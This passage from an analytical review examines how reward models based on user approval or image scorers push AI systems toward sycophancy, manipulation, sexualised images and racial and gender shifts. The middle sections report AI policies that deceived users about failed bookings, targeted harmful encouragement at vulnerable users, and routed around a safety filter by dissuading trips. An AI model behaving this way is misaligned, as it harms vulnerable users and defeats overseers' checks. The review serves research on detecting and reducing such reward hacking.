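Independent evidence supports one part of OpenAI's account, that user ratings can favour harmful replies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with a chatbot and flagged those that could leave users less in control of their own beliefs or decisions. For every type of risk in the study, flagged conversations that users had rated received a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations in general. Users may have liked these conversations for other reasons, but a reward model trained on the ratings would still learn to favour them.

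Han and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of such a reward, because their three versions of Meta's chatbot differed only in how much weight they gave predicted hearts. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users. The table compares the version that gave predicted hearts no weight with the other two.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score |
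|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% |

The safety score also fell, by a similar amount in both versions. A developer who looked only at user reactions would have launched the version with the larger fall in helpfulness.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the heart-emoji model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users, but the model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Optimising for its score made the chatbot more cheerful and halved the number of follow-up questions it asked. The extra hearts came mostly from role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a user may be vulnerable and a follow-up question could reveal a problem.

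Han and colleagues say the scores fell partly because more training effort on hearts left less for helpfulness and safety. This resembles the weakening that OpenAI described. However, the safety and helpfulness scores come from reward models, and the researchers did not count harmful replies or measure sycophancy.

They also tried to fix the reward itself by using a safety classifier to remove training examples in which users had reacted badly to a proper refusal, but this barely reduced the bias. They suggest counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but leave that for others to test.

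Another team at Meta used approval more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Meta's messaging apps. The team tried predicting five user reactions and kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. These helped select examples for the model to imitate, while the main reward in reinforcement learning came from annotators' preferences. The team still considers it an open question how to use such reactions directly in reinforcement learning.

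Even this more cautious recipe produced one over-optimised version. A reward model based on user conversations scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while one based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta released it to some users, a measure of how much they used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning. These checks protect engagement more than they protect users, since a sycophantic model that people enjoyed could pass both.

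### A controlled change to the reward mixture

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) tests more directly whether sycophancy depends on the mixture of rewards. The researchers trained SmolLM3-3B, a small language model, on different combinations of three reward terms: one for answers that are more common than expected, one for accurate predictions of how common each answer is, and one for correctness.

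| Reward | Change in sycophancy | Change in accuracy when the user states a view |
|---|---|---|
| First term only | +0.24 | −0.29 |
| First and second terms, equal weights | −0.19 | +0.13 |

One reward increased sycophancy when used alone but was part of a mixture that reduced it. The second term alone worked nearly as well as the full reward. The researchers could not explain this, because that term does not depend on which answer the model gives.

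Their results also show that a sycophancy score can mislead. In another test, the prompt described how the model's answers would be scored. Training on the first term alone then appeared to reduce sycophancy by 0.24, but accuracy fell by 0.25. A model that always gives the same answer never changes it to agree with a user, so it appears free of sycophancy even when the answer is wrong.

### Simulated users who reward harmful advice

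In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with user approval as its only reward. Other language models played the users, because repeated tests on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and initially behaved well in almost all of the tests.

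| Setting | What earned approval | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim the booking had worked, or discourage the trip |
| Advice about a risky first step, such as smoking | The user taking the step and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
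| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in models from Google's Gemma-2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In these tests every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy setting with a group of users in which only 2% would approve of harmful encouragement. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to advise everyone else properly. It also learned to target the 2% when the notes gave other clues instead of mentioning gullibility.

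A policy can learn to give harmful encouragement even when only 2% of users are vulnerable, or one for every 49 ordinary users. If the policy could not tell the two groups apart, harmful encouragement would raise total reward only if it gained more than 49 times as much from a vulnerable user as it lost from an ordinary one. Once the policy can tell them apart, it can give harmful encouragement only to vulnerable users and good advice to everyone else, so it loses no reward. Average ratings from a user trial would then look excellent.

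Williams and colleagues tried two safety measures. The first was to mix examples from public datasets on safe and harmless behaviour into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm. They did make the policy look safer by improving its scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy, but these tests had often failed to detect the harmful policies even without the added examples.

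Second, GPT-4o-mini reviewed the training conversations and removed those it judged harmful. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the policy from lying about failed bookings, but the policy learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go in such bad weather. The reviewer was less likely to recognise this as harmful. In the therapy and political settings, the reviewer could identify blatant cases, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that were not removed.

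The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They call the setting with risky first steps unrealistic, and nobody knows what share of real users would reward such replies. They also added safety through extra data and filtering rather than a second reward. Their results show what harmful behavior a policy can learn from approval when safeguards are weak, but not how much weight a separate safety reward would need to prevent it.

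### Preference and rules in Sparrow

DeepMind's research chatbot Sparrow combined separate rewards for preference and safety. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained one model to predict which reply annotators would prefer and another to estimate whether Sparrow had broken each of 23 written rules, such as those against threats and financial advice. They put both scores on a common scale before adding them, and included smaller rewards for valid and concise replies.

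The researchers also trained versions on preference alone. Annotators much preferred these versions' replies to the original model's, but could more easily make these versions break the rules. Adding the rule reward and training on hostile prompts each reduced violations, and combining them worked best. This is clearer evidence about rewards than the GPT-4o case, because the researchers trained the same starting model with different rewards and compared the results. People who tried to make the finished system break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

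Sparrow's rules against stereotypes, insults, subtle slights, and medical and legal advice did not reduce violations of those rules. The researchers had collected less data on these rules to protect annotators' well-being. They also suspect that many annotators who chose between replies had never worked with the rules, and so sometimes preferred a reply that broke one. If so, the preference reward would have encouraged behaviour that the rule reward penalised.

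Social bias increased on two of three tests after training. The tests use a score from −1, when answers always go against a stereotype, to 1, when they always follow it. On Winogender, which tests how models link pronouns to occupations, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10. BBQ is a set of questions about people from different groups, and some of the questions lack the information needed to answer them. On those questions, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. On the third test, the model was about equally biased before and after training.

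The increase in bias on BBQ seems to come mainly from Sparrow answering "I don't know" less often. When it guessed, its answers tended to match the stereotype. Rewarding helpful answers could have trained it to guess, but the researchers measured bias only before and after training, so they could not tell which reward was responsible.

The rule model would have missed some of this bias even if it had worked perfectly, because it scored one conversation at a time. It could penalise a claim that women make poor scientists, but detecting a habit of rarely mentioning women when users asked about notable scientists requires comparing many answers, since each one might be acceptable alone.

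### Creature words and the audit that traced them

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit that the company traced to a particular reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose 175%, and use of "gremlin" rose 52%. OpenAI first checked these words after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, but did not find the increase alarming. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the company then looked for the cause.

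"Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses. The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

OpenAI examined the rewards by using its coding tool, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. A reward unaffected by the words would be expected to do so in about half.

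Comparing a policy's own outputs is a less precise test for reward bias than using matched pairs, because outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. The reward could have been correctly scoring that playfulness rather than the goblins. The 76.2% figure also doesn't show how large the differences were. These limits may not matter much for finding the source of a habit, since training reinforces whatever the high-scoring outputs share. Retraining the model without that reward would have given stronger evidence, but OpenAI did not report doing so.

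The habit also spread beyond the personality the reward was meant for. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks this got worse because later models were trained to imitate some of the model's writing, and it found many creature words among the training examples for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

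OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so its developers added an instruction to Codex that forbids talk of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full.

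If a reward favoured flattery or contempt in one personality, that habit might spread beyond it in the same way. Restricting a reward to certain prompts, as Meta did with predicted hearts, does not guarantee that its effects will be limited to those prompts. But the goblins may have spread unusually easily, since other rewards were unlikely to penalise them. A safety reward might suppress a harmful habit outside the original setting if it could detect it.

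Unusual words are also much easier to search for than sycophancy. Nie and colleagues run a similar check, which also depends on someone choosing the features. Before training, they compare how often features such as emojis or the phrase "I feel like" appear in preferred and rejected replies, and they track those features after each stage of training. To look for sycophancy, a developer would need people or a classifier to label replies that endorse a user's doubtful belief or risky plan. The developer could then compare each reward's scores for those replies with its scores for frank replies to the same prompt. For the GPT-4o update, this could have shown whether the thumbs reward gave agreement higher scores and whether the primary reward still gave it lower ones.

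## Sexualised and stereotyped images from biased image scorers

The evidence is more direct for image generators than for chat assistants, because researchers can take one picture, raise its score and see what changes. With chat assistants, it is usually hard to show which reward caused a harmful reply.

### How scorers steer an image generator

A text-to-image generator turns noise, a grid of random numbers, into a picture that fits a prompt. Image reward models then score the picture. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited six widely used image reward models.

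| Scorer | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| PickScore | Which picture users of a web app would choose |
| HPS (Human Preference Score) | Which picture annotators would rank higher for quality and match to the prompt |
| ImageReward | How annotators would rank a picture after rating its match to the prompt, realism and harmlessness |
| CLIP | How well a picture and a caption match |
| VQAScore | How likely a question-answering model is to say that the picture shows what the prompt describes |
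| LAION-Aesthetics | How good a picture looks, whatever the prompt |

Developers use such scores to select training data, to train generators and to pick the best of several pictures. They can also leave the generator unchanged and adjust the noise it starts from. The audit did this with a method called ReNO, which repeats the following step 100 times:

new noise = old noise + η · gradient of [ K(noise) + λ · R(picture, prompt) ]

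The gradient is the direction in which the bracketed expression rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. K keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise, and λ sets the weight on the reward R. Like best-of-n, this method finds a higher-scoring output without any training, but it adjusts the noise step by step instead of drawing many outputs at random.

### Sexual content

Abdel Magid and colleagues wrote about 500 prompts by combining two genders, six racial or ethnic groups and 35 everyday situations. A typical prompt is "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". They used three generators that turn noise into a picture in one step: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α.

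Two programs assessed each picture before and after optimisation. One rated it neutral, low, medium or high for not-safe-for-work (NSFW) content, and anything above neutral counted as NSFW. The other measured how much of the visible person was bare skin, leaving out the face.

PickScore caused the largest increase on both measures. On average, it raised the NSFW rate by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. (The paper gives these as percentages, but its formula subtracts the rate before optimisation from the rate after it.) Exposed skin increased 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male ones. In some examples, the subject's clothes disappeared or the pose became sexual, though neither was requested in the prompt.

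ImageReward and the aesthetic scorer also raised the NSFW rate more for female subjects on SD-Turbo. ImageReward's annotators had rated pictures for harmlessness, but this did not fully prevent the problem.

The 19 points include pictures that the classifier rated only "low", so they don't mean that a fifth of the pictures became pornographic. The classifier may also flag women's bodies more readily than men's. But the skin measure, which doesn't depend on a judgement about what is sexual, shows a similar gap, so the classifier alone probably didn't create the difference.

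### Changes of race and gender

The researchers also tested whether raising the score changes who appears in the picture. Each prompt named one of 15 occupations but no race or gender, as in "photo of a doctor". Generators seldom draw a Black woman for such a prompt, so the researchers searched for starting noise that would produce one. They made reference pictures of a Black female doctor with another generator, then adjusted the noise until the plain prompt gave a similar picture. They tried this for every combination of occupation, gender and four racial groups.

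They then optimised the noise for one scorer and labelled the person's race and gender before and after. To do this, they used CLIP to turn portraits of real people who had stated their own race and gender into lists of features. Each generated picture got the label of the group whose average features were closest to its own.

| Scorer | Non-White subjects labelled White after optimisation |
|---|---|
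| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

HPS and ImageReward changed the subject from Black to White in more than 80% of images of Black subjects, while White subjects almost always stayed White. ImageReward also changed more than 39% of female subjects to male, and CLIP changed more than 26%.

These percentages may exaggerate the scorers' influence. The starting noise was unusual, since it took a long search to find noise that made the generator draw someone it rarely draws. Almost any change to that noise might bring back the generator's usual White doctor, whatever the scorer's biases. The labels are also uncertain, because CLIP assigned them, with no reported human check. A change in lighting could have moved some pictures closer to the White average without changing the person much.

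### Tracing the changes to the scores

Abdel Magid and colleagues also ran the optimisation in reverse to lower the score. Non-White subjects then kept their race more often, and with HPS and ImageReward more of the other subjects became Black. This is good evidence that the scorers influenced the direction of the change, because if any disturbance of the noise brought back the generator's usual picture, lowering the score should have done so too.

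The audit also included a control called Incompression, a formula that measures fine detail in a picture. The formula was not trained on any data, so it cannot have absorbed human preferences, and it could show how much a picture changes when its noise is optimised for something unrelated to people. However, the control adds little support because the paper shows its results only in charts, does not discuss them, and describes the control as rewarding fine detail in the main text but penalising it in the appendix.

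Another test ran the scorers on existing pictures, without the generators, much like the matched-pair test for text. The pictures came from three collections in which the people differ mainly in race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest on average, even when the prompt described a "dishonest" person. This fits the shift towards White subjects. VQAScore ranked White people highest for flattering prompts but much lower for unflattering ones.

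The gender gaps were largest for occupations. Male faces tended to score higher for jobs held mostly by men in the United States, and female faces for jobs held mostly by women. But male faces also scored higher for a substantial number of jobs held mostly by women, and the reverse did not happen.

Some of the pictures also differed in details such as earrings, facial hair or background, which made the match imperfect. The test varied race and gender but not clothing, so it cannot explain why PickScore increased nudity.

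*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found a different racial pattern for HPS. The study scored generated pictures of people from seven ethnic groups doing 42 everyday activities. Two versions of HPS scored pictures of White people slightly below average. HPSv2.0 gave its highest scores to pictures of Middle Eastern people and HPSv2.1 to pictures of Latino people, although the differences were small. HPS therefore does not favour White people in every set of pictures, and some of the shift in the audit may have come from the generators.

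### Evidence from training

Noise optimisation pushes a single picture a long way towards a high score, whereas training changes the generator for every prompt. Developers also often limit that change by penalising drift or stopping training early. The audit's percentages therefore do not predict how a trained generator would behave, though studies of training have found some of the same effects.

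*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that training on PickScore led to more NSFW pictures than training on HPSv2, even for innocent prompts. It attributes the difference to the data used to train the two scorers. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of web users' choices between pictures that includes many NSFW prompts. The developers of HPSv2 used ChatGPT to clean many of their prompts. If users who wanted sexual pictures chose the more explicit of two, PickScore could have learned to score bare skin higher whatever the prompt. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite earlier work that found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic.

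In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) trained a face generator on PickScore. The faces became younger and more often female, and non-White faces often became White. A second generator, trained on HPSv2.1, also produced more attractive faces as training went on.

The same bias can override a prompt. When the researchers optimised noise for HPSv2.1 with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the average attractiveness of PixArt-α's pictures rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HPSv2.1 score also rose, from 0.284 to 0.348, so the scorer rewarded pictures that contradicted the prompt. The attractiveness figures are estimates from a program that matched human labels 81% of the time.

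People seem to have this bias as well. In a study by Mannering and colleagues, 47 participants ranked faces that they believed were all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real faces, participants tended to give higher ranks to those they found more attractive, even when asked to judge only image quality. The bias was weaker in that case than when they ranked by aesthetic preference. They rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced those ratings.

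A scorer can also shape a generator before it is trained on rewards. Developers used the LAION-Aesthetics scorer to choose training pictures for early versions of Stable Diffusion. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined the roughly 1.2 billion pictures that passed the scorer's lowest cut-off. Among the highest-scoring pictures, captions mentioned women more often than expected, and men or LGBTQ+ people less often. The scorer had learned mainly from the ratings of English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. If a developer selects data with this scorer and later uses it as a reward, its bias affects the generator at both stages.

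### Whether several scorers cancel or compound the bias

Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised for one scorer at a time and report no combinations. When a developer adds scores together, their biases add in the same way:

combined bias = w_1·b_1 + … + w_K·b_K

Here b_k is the bias of scorer k and w_k is its weight. Biases can cancel only if they are in opposite directions. If only one of two equally weighted scorers favours bare skin, the combined bias is half as large. In the earlier example of a reward bias of 0.2 and a β of 0.1, halving the bias would lower the share of favoured outputs only from 88% to 73%.

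Many scorers give higher scores to more attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues edited photographs of faces to change one feature at a time and measured how strongly each change correlated with the score. Of the 40 features, attractiveness had the strongest correlation for PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and a similar scorer called MPS, at between 0.49 and 0.68. For ImageReward, the correlation with attractiveness was 0.30.

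In one example, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored an attractive face with visible flaws, made by a 2022 generator, higher than a cleaner but unattractive face made by a 2026 generator. Any weighted sum of the four scores with positive weights would therefore also rank the attractive face higher.

The scorers differ in their gender bias. Cai and colleagues measured the gap between each scorer's scores for pictures of men and women, then trained the same video generator on each scorer separately. The table gives the gap in standard deviations, where positive values mean higher scores for men. The shares of men come from the paper's gender score.

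| Scorer used in training | Score gap, men minus women | Share of videos showing men |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |

An equally weighted sum of HPSv2.0 and PickScore would still favour men by about 0.24. To cancel the gap, PickScore would need about five times the weight of HPSv2.0, so the reward would consist mostly of the scorer that increased nudity the most in the audit.

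No mixture of the two scorers would remove the bias for pictures of Indian people, because both favoured men. The size of a gap is also a poor guide to its effect, because HPSv2.1 had a slightly smaller gap than PickScore but changed the videos more.

The closest evidence on a real combination of reward models comes from T2V-Turbo-V1, a video generator that other developers had trained on HPSv2.1 and two scorers for how well a video matches its prompt. Cai and colleagues found that 92% of its videos showed men, up from 88% for VideoCrafter-2, the model it was built on. Training on HPSv2.1 alone had sharply lowered that share. The two added scorers may have outweighed HPSv2.1, but nobody trained otherwise identical versions with and without them.

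This combination did not make the videos more racially diverse, although the paper reports that White overrepresentation fell from 0.69 to 0.64. The score is meant to be a group's share minus one seventh, so no group could score below −0.14, yet one scores −0.25. The published scores add up correctly only if each model's baseline is an equal share among the groups that appeared in its videos. On that reading, White people made up about 89% of subjects both before and after training. The chance that two videos of the same activity showed different ethnic groups fell slightly, from 12.5% to 11.2%.

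### A second reward in image training

Studies that train image generators on several rewards have mostly looked at picture quality. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) first trained a generator only on GenEval, which tests whether the requested objects appear as described. The generator drew the right objects but simplified the scene or left out the background. When they added HPS as a reward, the scenes became richer again, and the reward hacking was milder and started later. The shortcuts could still become dominant with enough training, so Liang and colleagues recommend stopping training early.

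A drift penalty mainly slowed the process. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that stopping early ends training before the collapse but doesn't remove the cause.

Liang and colleagues supported this finding with example pictures and did not measure nudity, race or gender. HPS, the reward that reduced the hacking, changed most non-White subjects to White in the audit. Adding it could therefore improve the backgrounds but also change the subjects' race, which GenEval would not detect.

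*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) found similar limits when combining HPS with an object detector. Training became more stable, but the pictures still had unnatural colours, duplicated limbs and distorted objects. The researchers then tested both scorers on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one flawed and one sound version. HPS scored the sound picture higher in only 53% of pairs, and the detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. Neither scorer reliably detects such flaws, so adding their scores together does little to discourage the flaws.

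A scorer designed to measure the missing quality worked better. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled pictures to write instructions for an AI judge that looks for these flaws. The judge ranked 80% of the pairs correctly. Adding this judge to HPS and the detector raised the generator's realism score from 0.48 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.60 to 0.52.

Similar methods may reduce biases against groups of people. Cai and colleagues trained a reward model to score women higher, and using it as the only reward model lowered the share of videos showing men from 90% to 65%. Mannering and colleagues instead adjusted the scores according to how attractive a face is. For HPSv3 and one recent generator, this cut the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09, but they did not train a generator on the adjusted scores.

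None of these experiments measured sexual content under a combination of scorers. A developer could add a penalty for bare skin to PickScore, but it would have to depend on the prompt, because a swimmer should show more skin than a surgeon. The penalty would also rely on a classifier, and if that classifier flags women's bodies more readily than men's, training could teach the generator to avoid drawing women.
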